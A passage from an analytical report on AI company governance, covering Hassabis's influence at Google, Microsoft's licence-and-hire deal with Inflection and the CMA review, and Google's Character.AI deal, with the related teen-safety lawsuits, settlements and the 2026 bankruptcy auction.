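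Even if both premises are true, they do not show that influence is better than ownership. If rules fail for the reason Hassabis gives, it matters even more who has residual control, the power to decide whatever the rules leave out. At Google, Pichai and Alphabet's board had that power, and Hassabis could only try to persuade them. He would also need to add to his third premise that the company will follow the trusted person's judgement when doing so is expensive.

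Turner objects that an executive faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board, with worse incentives. The executive owns shares, likes his colleagues, and feels he belongs at the company. Nobody outside sees his arguments or learns when he gives way. A board may fail too, but a well-designed one leaves a record. Turner also objects that Hassabis had his seat throughout the negotiations, and Google's contract still contains no known binding limit.

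Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who still works at DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*. He lists the ethics board that met once, the bans that Google adopted in 2018 and dropped in 2025, and the Pentagon contract, which he treats as the test of Hassabis's bet on trust. The list also helps Hassabis's case, since most of the items are formal commitments that failed. Kirsch could reply that none of them gave an outsider the power to stop Google, and that Hassabis had stopped asking for outsiders to have that power.

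### What would show that influence worked

A defender of Hassabis can always say that Google's contract would have been worse without him. OpenAI's contract offers an imperfect comparison. OpenAI seems to have obtained better terms, but it also faced a public backlash, after which Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. That would suggest that public pressure achieved more at OpenAI than private influence did at Google.

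Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leadership cared about these issues and would not accept an all-lawful-use deal. He wrote a memo explaining why it would accept one. The managers were wrong even though they knew the leadership better than he did, which counts against the idea that insiders can tell how much influence they have.

The withdrawal from the drone contest counts in Hassabis's favour only if he had something to do with it. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking Hassabis is equally likely to have real influence over military contracts or almost none. Suppose also that real influence would have produced a binding limit in the Pentagon contract 60% of the time, and weak influence 10% of the time. The absence of a limit then lowers the probability of real influence from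 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If such a withdrawal is twice as likely when he has real influence, the probability rises to about 47%. If the reviewers would have reached the same decision without him, it stays at 31%.

Google could settle much of this by releasing the contract drafts, which would show whether anyone at the company asked for binding limits and what the Pentagon offered. The records of the drone review would show who pressed for the withdrawal. Google's future conduct may also help, now that Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind. If the company starts bidding for the kind of weapons work it turned down in February, it is more likely that he had been keeping it from some of that work, although a change in the Pentagon's demands could also lead Google to bid.

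Executives who rely on private influence could also make their claims testable without revealing secrets. Before a negotiation, they could give a trusted outsider a sealed note stating the terms they want and what would make them resign. Nobody has reported that Hassabis or Dean did anything like this in 2026.

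## Microsoft and Inflection, 2024

Demis Hassabis stayed at Google and relied on his influence there, but Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with him, left. In March 2022 Suleyman started Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, who had pledged money to help DeepMind leave Google. Suleyman wrote a mission into Inflection's legal form, but this did not prevent Microsoft from hiring almost everyone at the company in 2024 without buying it.

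### A mission in the charter

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), in *An Inflection point*, gave its stated purpose as building AI products that "improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms, working for the common good and benefiting present and future generations. The founders called this legal structure "a modest step in the right direction". The purpose is so broad that it probably wouldn't clearly forbid any product Inflection might have wanted to sell.

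Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot, in May 2023. The founders meant it to be a coach, confidante and sounding board more than a search tool. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had raised $225 million before showing anyone a product. Inflection raised another $1.3 billion that year in a round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, according to AIwire. Microsoft was therefore an investor well before it hired Inflection's staff.

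In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies, including Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, such as letting outside experts test their models before release. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) gave more detail that October. Under the policy, a model that failed internal evaluations could not launch. The safety team was "not beholden to a product or technical team" and could delay a launch or scrap a feature, even when colleagues disliked the decision. Inflection also hired mental health professionals to test sensitive conversations and began checking whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

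In August 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Leong (2023) in *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, wrote that Inflection seemed much worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at planning for models that turn against their makers' intentions. The October policy addressed only part of this criticism, since it dealt mostly with harmful content, misuse and security. Still, the safety team's power to stop a launch was a real check, and more power than DeepMind's ethics board is known to have had, but Inflection's management had created the team and could abolish it.

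### What Microsoft paid for

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining to form a new organisation, Microsoft AI. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The fullest account of the terms comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists five arrangements but blanks out the amounts, which press reports partly supply:

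1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the great majority accepted.
2. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The fee was $620 million, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post.
3. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring, for about $30 million.
4. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend it. Siegler, quoting The Information, puts the renegotiated line at $140 million.
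5. Microsoft agreed to lend back some of the people it had just hired, to help Inflection through a transition period.

A source told Fast Company that the deal, including the pay packages, was probably worth more than $1 billion. Suleyman's pay included Microsoft shares that vest over ten years, which gave him a strong reason to stay.

Inflection used the licence fee to repay its investors. Those in the first major round were to receive 1.5 times their money and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times, and all would keep their shares, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. Paying everyone in full would have cost about $1.77 billion (1.5 × $225 million + 1.1 × $1.3 billion), and Microsoft's $650 million covers little more than a third of that. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* says Inflection added cash it already had. But the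 remaining $1.1 billion is a lot for a company that had been buying computing for a year and was asking its cloud supplier for a partial refund. Perhaps not everyone received cash. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) mentions payments only to Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors", and Microsoft, which was also an investor, would have had little reason to fund its own repayment.

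Hoffman had several interests in the deal. He was a co-founder and director of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* noted, a member of Microsoft's board. These roles are not evidence that he acted improperly, and other investors also got their money back. But most of the people best placed to insist on a promise about the mission were about to be repaid or hired.

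### Why nobody had to promise anything about the mission

Because Microsoft was not buying Inflection, the shareholders did not get the vote they would normally have had on a sale. They did have to agree to the waiver, which the CMA says was a condition of Microsoft's job offers, so shareholders who cared about the mission could in principle have asked for something in return for signing. The shareholders are known to have received only money. The CMA's description of the agreements includes no promise about safety or the public-benefit purpose, although the redacted passages could contain one.

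The form of the deal helps explain this. When a company buys a lab, it takes control of it, and the sellers can ask how it will use that control. Microsoft was not going to run Inflection, so it had no obvious reason to make promises about Inflection's mission. It told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. It probably also wanted to avoid a challenge from regulators. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, reported that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition, and Fortune (2024) said it was impossible to imagine an outright purchase without such a challenge.

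Inflection's duties as a public benefit corporation only weakly constrained the deal. Its directors had to weigh the public-benefit purpose when they signed the licence and the waiver, but they could reasonably have argued that the lab was struggling to keep up, that the staff might leave anyway and that the money would let the company carry on. Only large shareholders could have challenged that judgement in court, and they had less reason to sue because they were getting their money back.

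The duty also belongs to a company's directors and does not follow employees who leave. An Inflection engineer who moved to Microsoft was then working for an ordinary corporation, on whatever her new managers chose. A public benefit corporation's directors can reject a buyer, but they have no power to refuse job offers for their staff. Microsoft paid for a waiver, so Inflection must have had some legal grounds to resist mass recruitment. The waiver's reported price of about $30 million, a twentieth of the licence fee, suggests those grounds were modest, though the two companies could divide the total between licence and waiver more or less as they liked.

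### How a team became an "enterprise"

The CMA decided on 4 September 2024 that Microsoft had, in substance, carried out a merger. The legal test is whether there is a "relevant merger situation", which exists when two enterprises cease to be distinct and either the target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply is large enough.

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, an enterprise means "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", whichever company carries them on. A firm that only buys equipment or recruits workers on the open market has not acquired an enterprise. In a 2015 case about SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry operator, the Supreme Court distinguished such "bare assets" from a combination of assets that lets the buyer continue the old business.

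Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each employee had individually chosen to resign, that its offers had not depended on how many accepted, and that the licence was meant to stop Inflection from suing when its former staff used what they knew. It also said that Inflection kept Pi and controlled its own future, while its former employees were working on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

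The CMA replied that AI models go out of date quickly, so the rights to one are unlikely to keep their value without people who can improve it. Inflection's staff brought established projects, shared know-how and habits of working together, which Microsoft could not have got by hiring the same number of strangers. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence. The transition agreement supports this view, because Inflection's new employees needed the old ones' help to keep the company going. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously applied the test to such a hiring deal.

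The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review, and Inflection's UK turnover was too small. The CMA instead used visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of these visits, with Inflection contributing less than five percentage points. Much of Microsoft's share came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the combined share would probably have been far smaller, perhaps below the 25% the law requires, so the CMA's power to review the deal may have depended on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

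The CMA found that it could review the deal, but cleared it without an in-depth investigation. Pi had few visitors and had not sustained its growth. Rivals saw little threat in its emotional style, and the CMA thought they could easily copy its features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plans to sell to businesses had barely begun, and none of the potential customers who tried its models found them more attractive than established competitors' products.

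This reasoning is sensible as competition policy, but it did not address Inflection's safety commitments. The CMA mentioned safety only in passing, as one measure of a model's performance, along with response time. It can block or change a merger only if the merger would substantially reduce competition. British ministers can intervene on a few other grounds, such as the variety of news media, but AI safety is not one of them. Losing a small lab's excellent safety team would therefore matter to the CMA only if enough customers had been choosing the lab's products because of that team.

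### Inflection without its founders

Sean White, who had worked on user experience and augmented reality, became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement. He brought in a new leadership team of Silicon Valley veterans, according to VentureBeat, and turned the company towards business customers. Later in 2024, Inflection released new models, Inflection 3.0, with tools that let companies adapt them to their own data and policies, as described in Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*. A year after the deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that White was more interested in practical uses than in pursuing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

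Inflection kept Pi running but restricted access to it. Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders* reported that Inflection had removed Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger in May 2024. In August the company announced a cap on free messages. In Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), White said the cap would save computing power without affecting many people, since some users were sending many messages a minute for hours. Inflection also let people export their conversations, which made it easier to move to a competitor.

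Inflection made another safety commitment after the staff had gone. In May 2024 it and Microsoft both signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. In late 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation group METR, included a framework from Microsoft and named Inflection among six signatories that had not published one. White's management signed two months after the deal, when it already knew how few of the lab's researchers were left. That weakens an argument Inflection could make, that a company no longer competing to build the most powerful models has little need for a framework.

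In July 2026 Inflection returned to the consumer market, announcing an updated Pi with better voice and memory and a new service, Pi Journeys, for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative (Inflection AI, 2026). The company still described itself as a public benefit corporation. It dropped the references to individual freedoms and the common good from its one-line mission, keeping those to well-being and productivity, but the press release does not show whether its charter has changed.

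The public-benefit purpose seems to have had little effect on any of this. It was compatible with a free companion, then software for businesses, then a companion again, so it can hardly have determined which one Inflection chose. The best case for its influence is that Inflection kept Pi, a costly free chatbot, running and gave users a way to leave with their data. An ordinary company might have closed Pi. But Inflection also had a commercial reason to keep it, since it served as a demonstration for business customers, as Microsoft had argued to the CMA. No shareholder is known to have sued over the purpose.

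### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, reporting directly to Satya Nadella, with Simonyan as his chief scientist. They worked mainly on Copilot. The CMA found that the former Inflection team had continued at least its consumer work at Microsoft, so part of the original aim, a personal AI for everyone, moved with the team.

At first, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI prevented Suleyman from building the most powerful models. It barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited how much computing it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman called this "a big limitation". It was the firmest known restraint on his work, and it came from a commercial contract unrelated to Inflection's mission. The restraint held because OpenAI was a separate company with an obvious interest in enforcing it. But OpenAI was also free to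 give it up in exchange for other terms, and it ended when the two companies renegotiated in 2025.

In November 2025, soon after the new terms, Suleyman launched the MAI Superintelligence Team. He promised a "humanist superintelligence", meaning safer models more centred on people. Simonyan and other core researchers moved to the project, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The language resembled Inflection's, but the promise was an executive's public statement, and Microsoft is not known to have given anyone outside the company a right to enforce it.

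Microsoft took Copilot away from Suleyman four months later, on 17 March 2026, when Nadella gave both the consumer and business versions to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had worked under Suleyman. Suleyman said the change would let him focus "all my energy" on superintelligence (Reuters, 2026), while GeekWire described it as a narrowing of his role. Both can be true, since Suleyman had wanted to build larger models but also lost the Microsoft product that most resembled Pi. By June Andreou was overseeing 11,000 people, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026).

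Nadella's memo about the change, quoted by Fortune (2026), linked the "superintelligence mission" to models with "real product impact". Microsoft also hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman. By August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described Farhadi as the Superintelligence team's leader and reported that his long-term mission was "self-sufficiency", meaning that Microsoft would build its own leading models. That is a reasonable goal for a company that had depended on OpenAI, but it isn't a safety mission.

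Suleyman, still Microsoft's AI chief, has continued to warn about the technology. In September 2026 he argued that Anthropic's way of training its model Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) contrasted that warning with Microsoft's rush to put AI agents into Windows 11. The contrast is a little unfair, because an agent that works on someone's PC need not be improving AI. A better test would be whether Microsoft has held back a model or research project because of Suleyman's concerns, and no such case is publicly known.

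### What could have moved with the staff

Suleyman's convictions probably moved with him, and Inflection kept its legal purpose. Of the three, the safety team's power to stop a launch is the most likely to have lapsed. Inflection wrote that power into its own policy, but then lost nearly all its staff, and Microsoft is not known to have adopted it. Microsoft has its own safety framework, but that is also an internal policy. Microsoft is not known to have made Inflection any promises.

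Suleyman had some bargaining power before he signed, because Microsoft wanted him and his team. He might have asked that any model his new group built pass a safety review that product managers could not overrule, and put that condition in Inflection's licence to Microsoft. Inflection remained a separate company and could have sued if Microsoft broke the condition. DeepMind's contracts with Google had been weak partly because Google came to control both sides.

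The protection would have been imperfect. Inflection depended on Microsoft's credit, and its new managers had little to gain from policing Microsoft, their largest source of money. The licence would also have needed to cover new models built by the former staff, since Inflection's existing ones would soon be obsolete. Microsoft might have refused these terms or offered less money. Suleyman had spent years at DeepMind negotiating for formal protections that Google never granted, so he may have thought a senior job was worth more than a contract clause.

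## Google and Character.AI, 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in November 2021, after the company refused to release a chatbot they had been building. The chatbot ran on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue to hold open-ended conversations. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts a plaintiff's allegation that the two engineers asked to release LaMDA to the public and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, because people tend to assume there is somebody behind the words they read.

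Google still wanted both men to stay and keep developing the technology. Pichai pleaded with them personally, according to Contrary Research, but Google's hesitancy had frustrated them. Shazeer described leaving as the next step in getting the technology "out there to billions of users".

Shazeer and De Freitas wanted independence because they found Google too cautious, whereas DeepMind's founders had wanted it because they feared Google would be careless with powerful AI. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI therefore raises a different question about who is responsible for a product's safety after its makers leave for the company that licenses their technology.

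Their start-up, Character Technologies, is better known as Character.AI, after its app. Users talk to chatbots called characters, which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals, or they design their own. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over. Investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put in $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. From May 2023 Google supplied the start-up with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

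### The August 2024 deal

On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that it would license its language models to Google and that both founders would return there (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). The licence was non-exclusive, but in April 2025 the defendants told the Florida court that Google was the only licensee. The reported price was $2.7 billion.

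Most of the staff did not move to Google. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that only some of the research team would join the founders there. Other press reports at the time put the number at about 30 of some 130 employees. According to the same reports, investors would receive $88 a share, which valued the company at about $2.5 billion, two and a half times its 2023 valuation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Shazeer had made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake.

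Google gave up its convertible note as part of the $2.7 billion deal, which left it with less of a legal claim on Character.AI than before. With the outside investors gone, the remaining employees reportedly became the main owners. Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel and a former Snap executive, took over as interim chief executive. At Google, Shazeer became a vice president and one of the leaders of Gemini, according to Futurism.

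Character.AI was in a better position than Inflection, which had lost nearly everyone, because it still had a popular app and roughly three quarters of its staff. But it had lost the people who knew how to build its models, so it changed its plans. In a post quoted by CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, the company said it would put more resources into post-training and might use other companies' models as well as its own. Post-training is the stage at which developers adjust how a finished model behaves, including what it refuses to discuss. The remaining staff could therefore make the chatbots safer, even if they could no longer build a new model from scratch.

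### A separation that suited the buyer

Character.AI's post described its own plans, and Google is not known to have made any promise about the company's independence. Like Microsoft with Inflection, Google had little need to make one because it had no evident wish to run the company.

As is usual in such deals, staying separate also let Google avoid taking on the start-up's liabilities, and Google was not expected to fix the app as an owner would be. Google has since relied on the separation in its defence. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reported Google's position that it has a licence but no ownership stake.

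Neither company has disclosed a term about users' safety. The agreement is not public, so it could contain one, but nobody outside the two companies could have relied on it. The founders had no obvious reason to ask for such a term, since they had left Google over its caution.

### Garcia's case against Google

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, both its founders, Google and Alphabet in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after using Character.AI for ten months. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into emotional and sexual conversations and that the company had designed them to seem human. She later said she wished to drop Alphabet as a defendant.

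Setzer died more than five months before Google's licence-and-hire deal, so the deal could not have contributed to his death. Garcia had to base her case against Google mostly on its earlier conduct. Her lawyers offered two main theories:

- **Google made a component.** A company that supplies a defective part can be liable for harm done by the finished product, as can one that takes a substantial part in building its component into a product and so makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied the specialised chips it could not run without.
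- **Google aided and abetted.** A company can be liable if it knows that another is doing wrong and gives it substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google knew the technology was dangerous from its own research on LaMDA, and supplied the computing anyway.

The complaint also alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and had then returned through a deal that left behind "a shell of a company". If that were true, the start-up's independence would have been a pretense from the beginning. The claim has not been tested at trial, and the known facts fit it poorly. Pichai reportedly begged the founders not to leave, outsiders invested $150 million, and most of the employees stayed after the deal and kept the app running for another two years.

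### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let nearly all of the case continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

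Conway found that Garcia could not support the component theory just by showing that Character.AI had used technology similar to LaMDA, because Google had published that technology for anyone to use. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed its intellectual property directly. Conway counted Google's cloud services against it as well, since the complaint described them as necessary to the product.

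The aiding and abetting theory required actual knowledge, not just carelessness, and help beyond ordinary business services. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA, if Garcia described it accurately, could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. She distinguished Google's cloud services from the services Twitter offers to everybody because Google had tailored them to one sophisticated customer.

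Two other parts of the ruling affected Character.AI more than Google. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and she gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point before they could raise it again.

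Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure behind the app. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

The theory about Google's knowledge was probably the easier one to defeat later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done about the risks after 2021. If Google believed Character.AI had dealt with them, it lacked the knowledge the theory requires. Knowing about the dangers of LaMDA in 2021 is also quite different from knowing about defects in another company's app two years later.

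A wider objection to the theory is that it could lead other companies to study dangers less or write less down. Google's researchers had looked for dangers and recorded them, and the company had held back the product, yet that record might later help make Google liable for somebody else's release. Garcia's side could reply that the claim against Google does not rest on its research alone, because Google had judged this kind of chatbot too risky to release under its own name, then supplied the computing and took a potential stake when two former employees released one.

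### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google before any jury heard these arguments, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) described families in Colorado, Texas and New York, one of which alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

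JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The Colorado cases took longer. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that by the end of July the parties had signed agreements but were waiting for judges to approve them, as the law requires when the plaintiffs are children.

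The settlement amounts and Google's share of them are not public. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and Google had good reasons to avoid a trial over a child's death, whatever its lawyers thought of the evidence. No court has found that the app caused a death, that Google supplied part of the app, or that Google knew the app was dangerous. Lawyers in later cases can cite Conway's ruling, but it does not bind other judges.

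Kentucky sued Character.AI and the two founders, but not Google, on 8 January, the day after the Florida filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. Some characters allegedly resembled figures from Paw Patrol and Sesame Street, and others called themselves therapists or doctors. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. No ruling on its claims has been reported.

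Kentucky named the founders, showing that a founder who moves to Google can still personally face claims about the old product. It is not known whether Google agreed to cover their legal costs, a common term when a company hires senior people.

### Where the safety measures came from

Character.AI announced its first substantial set of protections in October 2024, on the day news of Garcia's lawsuit broke. They included stronger filters for minors, a reminder after an hour of use and a notice directing users to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after families in Texas sued, the company described a separate model for teenagers. It added tools for parents in 2025.

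On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced the largest change, an end to open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day. It would also introduce new age checks. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

The deal with Google probably had little to do with any of this. No known term required it, and Google has insisted that it does not manage the app. The app's age rating did change at about the time of the deal, which could suggest a connection. Someone preparing the agreement may have wanted the rating raised, but no evidence of that has emerged, and the company already knew of Setzer's death or soon would.

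Lawsuits explain the timing of the 2024 measures much better. They also gave Character.AI a financial reason to go further once Conway had ruled that design choices such as missing age checks could make it liable. But the company did not announce the ban on open-ended chat until five months after her ruling, and by then regulators were pressing it too. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Character.AI, Google's parent and five other companies to explain how they protected children from harm by companion chatbots. California passed a law on such chatbots in October, and two US senators proposed banning them for minors the day before the company's announcement. Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban.

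So the courts probably started the process, and regulators and lawmakers pushed the company to its most costly step, the ban. The company's managers deserve some credit for acting before any law or court order required them to. But since the ban was voluntary, they or their successors could reverse it. In October 2026, forty attorneys general raised concerns in the company's bankruptcy case that the limits were incomplete and that a future buyer could remove them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

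### The Justice Department's inquiry

Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that antitrust lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google said that it was happy to answer regulators' questions and that Character.AI remained a separate company.

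The department can challenge an acquisition even if the companies did not have to report it in advance. It would have to persuade a court that a licence and some job offers amounted to an acquisition, a view the UK authority took of Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024. It would also have to show harm to competition. As of early December 2026, the department appears to have announced neither a case nor an end to the inquiry.

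A remedy would now be hard to design. A court cannot order researchers back to a former employer, and by late 2026 Character.AI's business could no longer use them. Antitrust law also does little for the app's users, as the Inflection review had already shown.

### Bankruptcy and a second round of hiring

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler reports that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, so it is hard to argue that the lawsuits or the ban on teenagers destroyed an otherwise healthy company. The Google deal may have weakened Character.AI by taking its best researchers, but the company was already spending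 heavily before they left.

A month before the filing, Disney had hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer. Anand took much of his technical team with him, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). Disney then offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. This was the second time in a little over two years that a much larger company had hired Character.AI's leader and technical staff and sought a licence to what they had built.

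The company held an auction for the rest. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million for the brand, app, models and user accounts. Disney bid $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence and "certain Company claims", which Character.AI did not specify. If those claims include any over Disney's hiring, the purchase would resemble the waiver Microsoft bought from Inflection. The two bids total about $52 million, or 2% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024.

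Smirks and Pangs is a company formed in November 2026 and owned by the investment fund Octave Fund I, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The court still had to approve both sales and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### What happened to the users

Users had no say in the Google deal and little more in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company told the court that it did not consider its roughly 163 million past and present users creditors and that emailing them all would cost too much, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. It would notify them through its blog and app instead. This hardly matters for most users, since the company owed them nothing. But someone who had been harmed by the app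 and had not yet sued could miss the deadline for making a claim.

Users' conversations were also for sale. Garcia had told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reported that the platform held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Oregon's attorney general objected that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete chats. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had proposed to protect users' data.

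Nine days after Oregon announced its objection, Character.AI said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. The states' pressure probably contributed to this term, which is firmer than anything known from the Google deal because it is part of a court-supervised sale. However, it would not by itself stop the new owner from letting minors open new accounts. The buyer promised in a public statement to maintain the app's safety standards, but the company is only a few weeks old and has no reputation to lose by breaking that promise.

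### Who carries the duty after the makers leave

Character.AI kept the app and its users after the 2024 deal, so on paper it kept the duty to protect them. But the deal took away much of the money and skilled staff the company needed to carry out that duty. The researchers went to Google, and most of the money apparently went to shareholders, including the founders.

The bankruptcy widened the gap. Filing for bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue an enforcement case, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect a penalty. The freeze does not normally protect Google or the founders, so families with new claims have more reason than before to sue them, on legal theories that no court has fully tested.

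Creditors might also try to recover some of the money that shareholders received in 2024. US law allows this in some cases if a payment left a company insolvent or with too little capital. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two years and two months after the deal, which is outside the two-year federal limit but within the four years that many states allow. The creditors would need to show how the money moved and the company's condition afterwards. No such claim is publicly known.

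Licensing a company's technology should not by itself make the licensee responsible for that company's product. Google had no evident authority over the app after August 2024, and companies would struggle to license technology from each other if this made them answerable to each other's customers. The argument for holding Google responsible is stronger if it did more than take a licence, as Garcia alleged it had in the years before the deal.

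The parties could have addressed the problem in the contract. Setting aside 1% of the reported price for users' claims and safety work would have created a $27 million fund, slightly more than the $24.7 million in cash that Smirks and Pangs bid for the whole platform, according to Faisal. They could also have made part of the licence fee depend on age checks or an outside safety audit.

Google's lawyers would have had a reason to resist the second idea. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a defendant owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable risk that it can control. A contract that let Google supervise the app's safety would have given future plaintiffs evidence of that control. The law may therefore encourage a large company to take the staff and the technology and ask as little as possible about the users. An independent trustee could have held the money and commissioned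 the audits without giving Google power over the app, but Google, Character.AI's investors and the founders would all have had to accept a little less money to pay for it.

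## Later deals that left a company formally independent, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI each left a legally independent company without the people who had built its models. Other large companies made similar deals between 2024 and 2026, with mixed results for the start-ups. Most of these start-ups made chips, robots, coding tools or training data and had no formal safety mission, so the deals show what happens to a company's independence, but only indirectly what might happen to its safety commitments.

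### Six deals compared

The prices below come mostly from press reports. The Windsurf price is from CNBC (2025), and the prices for Nvidia's two deals are from The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

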